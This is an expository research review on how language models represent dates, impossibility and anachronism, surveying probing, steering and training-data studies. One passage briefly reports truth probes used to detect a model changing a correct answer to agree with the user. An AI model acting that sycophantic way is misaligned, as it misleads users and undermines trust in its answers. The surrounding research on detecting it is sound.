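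Writing out its reasoning helps a model less when it doesn't know which facts it needs. Wang and colleagues gave thousands of facts to two models from 2024 and asked them to compare entities whose values they could work out only through chains of other comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo scored 33.3 percent when it answered directly, the same as guessing, and 31.3 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. The right facts are easy to find for the Lincoln sentence, because judging it takes only two dates.

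Researchers can also test whether a model uses the dates it writes without access to its activations. They can change "1865" to "1965" in the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the answer becomes that Lincoln could have used the microphone, the model is using the written date. If the answer is still that the sentence is an anachronism, the model may have detected the error, or it may have reached its answer without using the written date.

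## Whether models represent impossibility in general

Once a model has computed that the microphone appeared after Lincoln's death, it still has to treat this as a reason to reject the sentence. It might have a general representation of impossibility, which would respond to Lincoln floating above the crowd as well as to Lincoln using a microphone. It might have a representation specific to anachronism. Or it might have neither, and instead represent many separate mismatches, such as old presidents with electronics or Romans with clocks.

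The simplest candidate for a general code for impossibility is a sentence's probability, since impossible events seldom occur in the text models learn from. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested this with pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Five models, the newest from 2023, gave the possible sentence the higher probability in 93 to 98 percent of such pairs. When the second event was merely unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they gave the likelier event the higher probability in only 74 to 84 percent of pairs, compared with 95 percent for people.

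Such comparisons don't show how much of a sentence's probability is unrelated to the event. Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, so the effect of rare words largely cancels out. Kauf and colleagues found that when one sentence in a pair scored high, the other usually did too, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. For people's ratings of pairs like the laptop one, the correlation was −0.29. An impossible sentence made of common words can therefore score higher than a possible one made of rare words, so no single threshold would sort individual sentences into possible and impossible.

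Even within pairs, probability can fail badly at identifying the impossible sentence. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared impossible events with events that were possible but odd. In its hardest test, the impossible sentence contained a word related to the topic and the possible one did not. For example, a car gets a parking ticket from "the brake" in the impossible sentence and from "the explorer" in the possible one. All the models tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, assigned the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time. In a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, no model of any size performed above chance on this test at any point in training.

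The Lincoln sentence resembles this hardest test, because microphones are associated with crowds and speeches. A model could easily assign a higher probability to it than to "Abraham Lincoln peeled a turnip before addressing the crowd at Gettysburg", which describes something he could have done.

### Four modal categories

A model's activations might separate the impossible from the unlikely even if its probabilities do not. To find out, Lepori and colleagues sorted events into four modal categories:

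| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | Chilling a drink using ice |
| Improbable | Possible but not commonplace | Chilling a drink using snow |
| Impossible | Breaks a law of nature | Chilling a drink using fire |
| Inconceivable | Contains an error of meaning, so that it could not be true in any world | Chilling a drink using yesterday |

They took minimal pairs from a study by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, in which someone bakes a cake inside a freezer (impossible) or inside a sigh (inconceivable). They used these sentences to compute a difference vector for each of the six pairs of categories. Hu, Sosa and Ullman estimate that sentences from the four categories are about equally common in text, so frequency alone should not separate them.

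The vectors were then used to sort pairs from three other datasets. One included biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. The other two included the example of the teacher and the laptop, and sentences like the one about the brake. In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories in these datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. They also did better than random directions and the main directions along which activations vary in ordinary text. Sentence probability was systematically wrong on the sentences with misleading related words, but the vectors remained reliable.

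Smaller models gave mixed results. Probability separated probable from inconceivable events better than the vectors did, so these models seem to have no single direction that represents both a cake inside a sigh and a laptop that goes shopping.

The results are weaker evidence about impossibility than they first appear. Kauf and Michaelov call a laptop buying something impossible, but in the four-category scheme it is inconceivable, because a buyer must be alive. Only the dataset with the two wings tests whether the vectors detect new kinds of violations of natural law.

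Lepori and colleagues also found that the distinctions appear in a consistent order:

1. inconceivable events from all the others
2. probable from impossible
3. probable from improbable
4. improbable from impossible.

The distinctions appeared in the same order from small models to large ones, from early layers to late ones, and over the training of one model, OLMo-2-7B. Young children also struggle most with the last distinction. Judging that Lincoln's microphone was impossible, rather than just unlikely, would require this last distinction. If that judgment also becomes available only in later layers, a model that recalls the relevant dates late would have few layers left in which to make it.

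### Cleaning a cloud

Sorting pairs is easier than judging one event at a time, which is what the Lincoln question requires. Lepori and colleagues therefore measured how far single sentences extended along three of their vectors, and fitted a logistic regression that used these three numbers to predict how many people would call an event possible. For each prediction, they left that event out of the fitting. These are some results for Gemma-2-9B, next to those of a regression that used only sentence probability:

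| Event | People who answered "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Probability barely distinguishes five hours from five years. The vectors put the three periods in the right order, and their middling value for five days matches disagreement among people. The regression on probability used only one number instead of three, but regressions on three random directions or three main directions of variation also did worse than the vectors.

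It is less clear what the vectors measure. The one that separates impossible from inconceivable events correlates with how easily people can picture what a sentence describes. The one that separates improbable from impossible events correlates with several things, including how likely people think the event is, how easily they can picture it, and whether the sentence makes sense and is grammatical. A sentence about Lincoln at a microphone would probably score high on most of these, because it is grammatical, makes sense, and is easy to picture.

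To check whether the vectors influence what a model writes, the researchers added them to the activations of two small models as the models completed sentences. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". With the vector for impossible events, its continuations included "new song" and "video game". The vectors had less effect in other cases. For example, Llama-3.2-3B still continued "Someone hit the ball with a" with "bat" when the researchers added the vector for inconceivable events.

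On average, the unsteered model assigned lower probability to the steered text as the steering moved from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But damage to the model would also make its text less probable, and the researchers compared the steered text only with unsteered text, not with text steered with random vectors. They describe the evidence as preliminary. The evidence is also limited to what a model writes, so it doesn't show that the vectors affect a Yes or No answer about whether something could happen.

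### History is not a law of nature

Chilling a drink with fire is impossible in any century, but Lincoln turning on a microphone breaks no law of nature, and the four categories have no obvious place for it. Presidents commonly turn on microphones, so a vector that detects only violations of natural law should not distinguish this sentence from an ordinary one. The sentences used to compute the vectors are also mostly about an unnamed "someone" at no particular time, so they did not depend on a date.

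Nobody appears to have published a test of these vectors on anachronisms. It would be a simple experiment. A researcher would compute the vector that separates improbable from impossible events, as before, and measure how far three new kinds of sentence extend along it:

| What the vector registers | Lincoln floats above the crowd | Lincoln uses a microphone | Lincoln speaks from a balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
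| Anything that could not have happened | High | High | Low |
| Broken laws of nature | High | Low | Low |
| Anything odd | High | High | High |

The balloon is there because the Union army used balloons in the Civil War, so a speech from one would have been bizarre but possible.

The words "Lincoln" and "microphone" might each raise the reading on their own. Writing r for the reading, a researcher could remove these separate effects by calculating

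[r(Lincoln, microphone) − r(Eisenhower, microphone)] − [r(Lincoln, letter) − r(Eisenhower, letter)]

As with the crossed pairs, the result is zero if the activation is only the sum of a code for the person and a code for the object. A positive result would mean that the model also represents something about the combination. That could be its rarity rather than its impossibility, so the researcher should repeat the calculation with pairings that are rare but possible, such as Lincoln shaking hands with Lydia Koidula.

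The presidents and technologies in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* would supply much of the material.

If the vector responded to the microphone but not to the balloon, models would seem to represent events ruled out by physics and events ruled out by history in the same way. Comparing dates would then be one of several computations that contribute to the same representation of impossibility. Removing the vector should make a model worse at recognizing both that Lincoln could not have floated and that he could not have had a microphone.

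If the vector did not respond, the model could still have a separate code for anachronism. The researcher could then compute a vector from anachronisms and test it on new people and technologies. If that vector failed too, scattered mismatches would be the more likely explanation. A simpler explanation for a negative result could be that the model checks dates only when asked, so the researcher should repeat the test with a question about possibility before the sentence.

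Some impossible events lie between the two kinds. Kauf and colleagues suggest testing sentences such as "She gave birth to her mother" and "The man was killed twice". Their words fit together, unlike those in the sentence about the laptop, but the order of events in a life makes the events they describe impossible. A vector that responded to these sentences but not to the one about the microphone might encode general rules about time without using historical dates.

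### Anomalies across the layers

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) looked for the layer at which odd sentences can first be told apart from sensible ones. It tested the 32-layer model Phi-2 on sentences such as "The baker near the school bakes bread" and versions that ended in "sunlight". A classifier could reliably tell the two kinds apart only from layers 18 to 30. It did best at layer 22, where it scored the odd sentence higher in about 72 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

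They compare this delay with human reading, in which the brain's response to a word that does not fit peaks after about 400 milliseconds. But their classifier received only the average of each layer's values. An anomaly that raises some values and lowers others could leave that average unchanged, so the signal may exist well before layer 18. Lepori and colleagues, who used whole activations, found that errors of meaning were the first kind to become readable.

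Contradictions can also be detected in a model's internal representations. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a shape that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. At layer 18 of 34, a probe separated coherent statements from the rest with 79 percent accuracy, adjusted for the unequal sizes of the two groups. A classifier that used only the length of each statement reached 54 percent. Lee tested the probe on cases it had not been trained on, so it had learned more than particular phrases. However, the coherent statements were all written as controls, so the probe may have detected a difference in how they were written.

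The model itself was much worse at naming the problem. It called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, although only 32 were, and it gave that label to half of the plain contradictions. Lee suggests that the model represents a broad disturbance more readily than its source. If the same is true of anachronism, a signal at "microphone" might indicate that something is wrong but not that the dates are the problem.

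### False, impossible or both

The sentence about Lincoln turning on a microphone at Gettysburg is false as well as anachronistic, so a model could reject it using a representation of falsehood alone. *The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark, describes a direction that separates true statements from false ones. To isolate impossibility, an experiment needs sentences that are false but possible, such as one in which Lincoln speaks at Gettysburg for two hours. Lee has since retitled the study of contradictions *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*. The new title suggests that a truth probe would be a poor substitute for an impossibility probe.

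Research on truth also shows how hard it is to establish that a representation is general. Truth probes trained on one task often fail on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the truth directions for different tasks were close to perpendicular, and concludes that models have no universal direction for truth.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues question that inference in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement, whose truth depended on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but was nearly useless for detecting when the model had changed a correct answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on everything together worked on everything, including those cases. So there is a direction that covers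 all the domains, even though probes trained on one domain do not find it.

When the researchers removed the most general directions from the activations, they could still find directions that identified truth in one domain and did little better than chance in the others. General and specific codes for truth seem to coexist. If impossibility works the same way, a model could have both a general code for impossibility and a separate one for anachronism. A vector computed from frozen cakes and fiery drinks might then fail on the microphone even though a shared direction exists. So a researcher should also train one probe on all kinds of impossibility together and see whether it works on each.

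The angle between two vectors is weak evidence as well, because activations vary far more along some directions than along others. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the directions with more variation. If the numbers in an activation vary independently, with variances s₁, s₂ and so on, the similarity of two directions a and b becomes

(a₁b₁s₁ + a₂b₂s₂ + …) ÷ √[(a₁²s₁ + a₂²s₂ + …) × (b₁²s₁ + b₂²s₂ + …)]

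The vectors a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0.6, −0.8) have an ordinary similarity of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so they seem to have little in common. But if the activations have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, the corrected similarity is 35.36 ÷ 36.64 = 0.97, and the two directions would sort most activations the same way. In the study, the corrected measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary one. An impossibility vector and an anachronism vector that look perpendicular might therefore still separate activations in much the same way.

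A general direction may also have little effect on a model's behavior. Steering Llama along the domain-specific truth directions made it more confident in correct answers, while steering it along the general one made it slightly worse.

### When the story allows it

In a story where a time machine brings Lincoln to the present, he can use a microphone without anachronism. Whether a sentence is anachronistic therefore depends on its context as well as its words. Kauf and colleagues cite experiments in which a suitable backstory made impossible events easy to process for both people and language models.

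It is not enough for the model to recognize fiction, because a microphone is still an error in a realistic novel about the Civil War. Nor is it enough to recognize a time machine. A test could put different texts before the same sentence:

| Text before the Lincoln sentence | Is the microphone an error? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A realistic novel set in 1863 | Yes |
| A time machine takes Lincoln to Gettysburg in 1990 | No |
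| A time machine takes Lincoln to Gettysburg in 1800 | Yes |
| A history in which someone invents the microphone in 1850 | No |

The last three rows require the model to replace a date and compare again. A model that stopped flagging anachronisms whenever it detected fantasy would fail to flag the microphone in 1800.

Researchers only partly understand how models encode "true in this story". Probes trained on real-world facts did well at classifying Ying's fictional statements, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". But Tolkien's novels and discussions of them are widespread online, so the model could recall Frodo's journey much as it recalls that Paris is in France. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) labels fictional statements as neither true nor false because they refer to things that do not exist. Neither approach tests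 a story the model has never seen, in which only the preceding text determines what is true.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual answers from false ones, then measured it again after various conversations. When a user declared it "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, the direction reversed too, so false answers looked factual. The researchers suspected that it tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new direction that remained correct on opposite day.

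The new direction could still flip. After a conversation in which a model claimed to be conscious, saying that it had conscious experiences looked more factual than denying it. Basic science questions were hardly affected. Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth between them.

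A science-fiction story presented as a story changed the direction much less than these role-plays did, which suggests that a model can follow a story without representing its contents as fact. After a time-travel story, a direction found with ordinary sentences might still mark Lincoln's microphone as impossible, even if the model correctly answers that the microphone fits the plot. The model would then have to represent the story's rules in some other way. If the model were playing a character who insisted that Lincoln used a microphone, the direction might reverse.

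Models also seem to have separate representations of what is true and what people of a period believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for falsehoods accepted in an earlier era had a direction nearly perpendicular to that of a truth probe. The truth probe might partly track how plausible a statement sounds. Still, a model writing as a doctor of 1863 would need this kind of distinction to endorse the medicine of the time without treating it as correct.

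Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A vector that makes a model reject the microphone in an isolated sentence might therefore do something else in the tenth chapter of a novel. A researcher would have to test it there too.

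## How training produces these representations

Training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, but many tokens are easier to predict if the model can identify the period of the text. Suppose that half of a model's training documents come from the 1860s and half from the 1990s. After "He sent her a", the next word is "telegram" in 20 percent of the 1860s documents and "fax" in 20 percent of the 1990s documents, and neither word comes next in documents from the other period. A model that ignored the period could give each word a probability of only 10 percent, for a penalty (the negative natural log of the probability) of 2.30 when either one came next. A model that identified the period could give the right word 20 percent, which lowers the penalty to 1.61.

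The saving on one word is small, but the same information helps with tools, names, prices and spelling throughout the document. An ideal predictor would average over the possible periods:

p(next word) = sum over periods of [p(period, given the text so far) × p(next word, given the period and the text so far)]

Each word in a text can help date it. If the spelling "to-day" is twenty times as common in old documents as in modern ones, and "telegraph" is five times as common, finding both multiplies the odds that a document is old by about a hundred, as long as the two words occur independently within each period.

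A text can reflect two periods. A novel written in 2010 and set in 1863 has the tools and names of 1863 but the spelling of 2010. To predict it well, a model has to distinguish the time of writing from the time of the story. Judging anachronism requires the same distinction, since a microphone is out of place in a scene set in 1863 but not in the author's preface.

A code for period would be useful for these reasons, but gradient descent might not find one. A model could instead learn a separate association for every pair of words. For 10,000 words whose use depends on the period, that would take about 50 million associations, while giving each word a position in time takes only 10,000 values.

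### A timeline from word counts

Simple statistics may be enough to produce a timeline. Karkada and colleagues developed a theory for word vectors, an older kind of language model that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. These models learn only from how often words appear near each other, compared with chance:

association(i, j) = log [p(i and j together) ÷ (p(i) × p(j))]

Training makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate their association. The theory's main assumption is that the association between two words that refer to times depends only on how far apart the times are. "1863" appears near "1865" more often than near "1900", and the same holds for other years with the same gaps.

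Suppose the vectors for 1800, 1850 and 1900 each have a dot product of 1 with themselves, neighbouring years have a dot product of 0.5, and 1800 and 1900 have a dot product of 0.25. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their dot products with themselves minus twice their dot product with each other. Neighbouring years are therefore √(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 apart, and 1800 and 1900 are √(1 + 1 − 0.5) ≈ 1.22 apart. The three years lie on a bent line with 1850 in the middle. The ends would be 2 apart if the line were straight, and all three distances would be equal if the years had no order.

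With more years, the calculation gives a smooth curve like the ones researchers have found in language models. Karkada and colleagues derived its shape mathematically and found a good match in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. The curve's largest coordinates change slowly from one year to the next, while smaller ones oscillate faster. A probe needs the smaller coordinates to tell nearby years apart, which may be one reason the dates probes recover are so rough.

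The timeline doesn't depend on texts that mention two dates together. In another experiment, the researchers deleted from the Wikipedia counts every case where two months appeared near each other. The months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August", and a handful of such seasonal words was enough to recover the order. The order could not be recovered from number words such as "one" and "seventeen", which have no season.

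Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year t, that changes how often many words occur:

p(word at time t) = p(word) × [1 + g(t − the word's own time)]

The function g is largest when t matches the word's own time. If two words depend on each other only through t, their association depends only on the gap between their times. Because many words carry information about t, deleting a few counts makes little difference.

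Historical time could work the same way. "Lincoln" appears near "cavalry" and "telegraph", and "microphone" near "radio" and "broadcast", so a model could place both on a timeline even if no text mentioned them together. The co-occurrence shortcut also starts from word counts, but it would lead a model to reject a meeting between Lincoln and Lydia Koidula. With a timeline built from their neighbouring words, the model could place both in the mid-nineteenth century. However, the deletion experiment covered only months, and nobody has repeated it with names and inventions.

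The assumption that only the gap matters is also at best approximately true over long periods. Li and colleagues collected similarity ratings from large models, which treated the same gap as smaller the further back it was. They found a similar unevenness in three embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, and therefore suggest that it is already present in the training text. But embedding models are neural networks too, so the unevenness could come from how they learned as well as from the text.

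### How much word vectors can explain

Finding a timeline in a language model's activations is less impressive if word counts already contain one. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test on the death years of historical figures, but represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. The probes' fit ranged from 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the set of vectors, compared with 0.785 for the smallest Llama 2.

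Averaging represents names crudely because it mixes everyone called Lincoln together. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors with a separate entry for each Wikipedia article. These were available for 63 percent of the people, and for those people the fit matched that of the smallest Llama 2, even though the vectors involve no processing of context.

Llama did better than the averaged word vectors mostly because it put more people in the right century. Both ordered people poorly within a century. Knowing the right century would be enough to tell that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop, but not that Lincoln couldn't have used a microphone.

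Barenholtz concludes that a probe's success does not show whether a model represents time or only word associations. Karkada and colleagues would regard the associations as the source of the representation. The two views are compatible, because a date code learned from word counts still represents dates if the model uses it. Barenholtz's comparison leaves out evidence of use, such as the experiment in which shifting a model's activations along a direction changed the birth year it gave for Karl Popper.

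### The year implied by a verb

The clearest link between training text and the year a model treats as the present comes from the verb-tense prompts of van Adrichem and colleagues. The point at which a model switches from "was" to "will" depends on that year. The researchers gave models the prompt "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and compared the combined probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They defined the model's implied current year as the first year for which the past forms were less likely than the present and future forms.

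In 13 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the year implied by their verbs differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, and never by more than two. An older method, based on how well a model predicts dated Wikipedia text, was off by 2.71 years. The implied year was also consistent across other sentences and when the verb came before the year. Questions about recent events and current facts gave no clear year.

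To see where the implied year comes from, the researchers studied OLMo2, whose developers published its training data. Its initial training had two stages, first on a broad collection of web text and then on a smaller, more selective mixture. For each stage, the researchers counted how often each year occurred with each tense, and applied the same definition of the current year to the counts:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
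|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" and a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of years and tenses in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models' tense probabilities changed with the counts from year to year, and the larger model's were close to the probabilities calculated from exact-phrase counts for each year. In this case, a model's representation of the present may be little more than a summary of its training text.

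Using distributed alignment search, the researchers found a direction in the larger OLMo2 that controls tense. It works at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. The direction might not be a timeline, because the search checks only tense, and a direction that only separated "past" from "not past" would also pass. That kind of direction would give 1865 and 1877 the same value, so it could not help the model recognize that a microphone is an anachronism for Lincoln.

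### Asking for the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as a request for a story about the current year, to find out what year a model treats as the present. They found that the answers came from something other than the year the model treats as the present.

Before any instruction training, the small OLMo2 gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied with the wording, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on examples of good answers, it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without any examples containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they instead added 200 to the years in the examples, it answered 2223. So learning to follow instructions made the answers consistent, and the dates in the examples determined which year the model gave.

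The stated year also seems to depend on different parts of the model than the tense does. The researchers switched off groups of layers at one token at a time and found that the tense depended mainly on the tokens of the year in the prompt. The tokens and layers that mattered for the stated year changed with the wording of the question.

The separation is clearest when someone tries to change the year. The researchers fine-tuned the small OLMo2 with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that gave the current year. They then set the prompt's year to each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model output the new year correctly in 94.6 percent of cases, but its verb tenses switched at that year in only 1.7 percent. The second test was strict because it required an exact match, but near misses do not explain the result, since the switch always stayed between 2019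 and 2030.

Other models showed similar gaps. The largest Qwen3.5 model in the study always stated the new year correctly but changed its tenses to match in only 53.3 percent of cases. Editing the small OLMo2's weights could produce the opposite result. Edits aimed at the model's tenses brought the implied year to within six years of each of the eight targets, but its stated year was still 2022 or 2023.

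In these models, knowing what year it is appears to involve at least two mechanisms that different stages of training produced and that researchers can change separately. Historical dates could work the same way. A model might have one mechanism for stating that Lincoln died in 1865 and another for selecting objects that fit in a scene with him, so correcting the first would not necessarily correct the second. This separation might also help explain why models write with hindsight when a prompt sets the year as 1914. The prompt may change the date they would state without changing the many habits of language that depend on the present.

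### Archaic bird names

Another experiment suggests that some aspects of period do change together. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names, no longer in use, from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The training covered only birds, but the model began to answer questions on other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites an answer that the United States has 38 states.

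Fine-tuning seems to have changed something that bird names share with political facts, as one would expect if GPT-4.1 has a hidden variable for period. The result would be hard to explain if the model stored the age of bird names separately from everything else about the past. The variable may be coarse. The model answered that the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889, but a model that had adopted the date of Audubon's book would have answered 26. This evidence is only one answer, however.

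Marks and colleagues interpret the result differently. In their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning changes which one it imitates when it answers as an assistant. Someone who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century and would also think that there are 38 US states. The model would still need to represent what belongs to that century, but fine-tuning would change only the character it plays. The dates the model itself associates with Lincoln and the microphone could stay the same.

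The model may instead have learned to write in the style of an old book, and the outdated facts may follow from that style. An and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that models closely link the two.

Measurements inside the model could help separate these readings. Researchers could apply a date probe to "Lincoln" before and after the fine-tuning, and check whether the year at which the model switches verb tenses moves back to the nineteenth century. If the answers changed but both measurements stayed the same, a change of character would be the better explanation. Van Adrichem and colleagues' results suggest that the switch would be hard to move. When they fine-tuned on examples with shifted years, it moved only to target years fairly close to the present.

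Researchers would need an open-weight model for this, and according to Clarke and colleagues the effect is much weaker in those. They strengthened it with training data in which a user called Michael always received archaic bird names, while other users received bird names from the same book that are still current. Qwen3-8B then answered general questions from Michael in a nineteenth-century manner 71.9 percent of the time, compared with 8.1 percent after training on the archaic names alone, and it rarely did so for anyone else. Since both lists were bird names from one book, the most obvious difference for the model to generalize from was that one list was out of date.

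### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also study where a sense of anachronism comes from by using a model trained without modern text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* uses GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million parameters, trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. An automatic judge dated both GPT-1914's continuations and the real books to the early twentieth century, but found GPT-4o's continuations modern.

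The researchers describe training a model solely on text from before a cutoff date as the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism. In practice, later knowledge can leak in. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Its developers had to remove library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes from the scanned books. An earlier model of nineteenth-century London sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Another model, Talkie-1930, correctly named the US president of 1936, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930.

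Luo and colleagues tested whether the date limits had worked by giving models descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, each with its year, and measuring

surprise = total penalty ÷ (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

Dividing a model's surprise score for a description by the description's length makes short and long descriptions comparable. This score rose in the historical models for events after their training cutoffs, but stayed fairly flat in a modern Llama model. Part of the rise may come from unfamiliar words rather than unfamiliar dates. Changing an event's date from 1850 to 1950 while keeping the rest of its description the same would help separate the two effects.

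TypewriterLM's training text covers both Lincoln and the microphone, so the model could in principle recognize our example as an anachronism. It has no dates for things invented after 1913, so it could not recognize Lincoln's laptop as one. A laptop would be just as unfamiliar in the hands of William Howard Taft, who was president until 1913. The training removes only the anachronisms that come from knowledge of later years, so the model could still give Julius Caesar a telephone.

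A better experiment would use a series of models whose training data ends at different dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a set of models of older Polish, lists several such series for English, including Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could give successive versions of ChronoGPT the sentence about a man speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The 2005 version's training data ends before Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007. If the activations at "iPhone" showed the same anomaly in the 2005 and 2010 versions, it would probably be a response to an unfamiliar word. An anomaly that appeared only in the later versions, and only when the scene was set before the iPhone existed, would be much better evidence that the model uses a date.

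Old text would also test the link between tense and the present. In a document from 1850, "In 1900 there" should continue with "will", but in one from 1910 it should continue with "was". TypewriterLM learned from both kinds of document, so without other context it might shift gradually from "was" to "will" as the year in the prompt gets later, instead of switching sharply at 1913. If the model infers when a text was written and uses this to choose its verbs, starting the prompt with a paragraph in the style of 1850 should move the switch to an earlier year.

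### Following a concept through training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses them to study how models learn the forms and meanings of words. For Pythia, a family of open models, it examines 27 checkpoints, from the random starting point to step 143,000. Eleven of these come from the first 512 steps, which lets the study capture changes very early in training.

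Van Adrichem and colleagues used OLMo2's checkpoints to track the implied and stated current year during training. The implied year stayed between 2020 and 2022 throughout the first stage, moved to 2023 or 2024 in the second, and then changed little. The stated year matched the data only after fine-tuning. This difference in timing is good evidence that the two years come from separate mechanisms, because a single representation of the current year should have shown up in both tests at the same time.

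No study appears to have followed how models learn to represent anachronism during training, but Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn which words go together before they learn more complex patterns. A model might therefore learn to represent rough periods early in training and to compare dates much later. Similarly, the distinction between improbable and impossible events was the last of four distinctions to emerge in the OLMo2 model that Lepori and colleagues followed.

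A researcher could run three tests at every checkpoint: whether a probe can date people and inventions, whether the model rejects unlikely pairings, and whether it handles crossed pairs such as the presidents and queens. If the model solved crossed pairs as soon as the probe could read the dates, comparing them might take little extra learning. A long delay would suggest that the model learned to compare dates only after it had learned the dates themselves. The researcher should check whether the dates had become more exact during the delay, since that would also improve the comparison.

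### Concept or by-product

A model that compares dates correctly may still have no concept of anachronism. It could have representations of dates that help it predict ordinary text, and a general ability to compare numbers that it uses when asked to compare dates. The "anachronism direction" that a probe finds might then be just a combination of date representations.

Training could reward a model for detecting anachronisms, even though they are rare in real texts, because they help predict what comes next. After "Lincoln turned on the microphone", the text is more likely to be a comedy, a time-travel story, a list of mistakes in films or a test question. A model that detected the anachronism could raise the probability of words like "time machine" or "error". One sign that a model had learned a general concept of anachronism would be that very different examples, such as Lincoln's microphone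 and the word "refueling" in a speech from 1712, produce the same internal signal and change the model's predictions in the same way.

Removing the signal would be another test. If the signal is a separate concept, the model should still be able to say when Lincoln died and when the microphone appeared, but should no longer treat the combination as odd. If the signal is only a combination of date codes, removing it should also impair the model's ability to recall those dates.

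The most direct experiment would control the training text. Researchers could invent a history with several hundred people and devices, in which devices both enter and leave use, so that no weighted sum of dates is enough to judge whether each pairing of a person with a device is possible. One small model would train on stories that contain only possible pairings. A second would train on the same stories plus a few impossible pairings, each followed by a remark that the storyteller has made a mistake.

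The researchers would then look in both models for a direction that separates new impossible pairings from new possible ones, using an untrained model as a control. If the direction appeared in both models, learning the dates would be enough to produce it. If it appeared only in the second, that model would have learned it because it helped to predict the remarks. They could also leave outdated customs out of the impossible examples and test the direction on them afterwards. If it responded to these too, it would have generalized beyond people and devices, as a concept of anachronism should.
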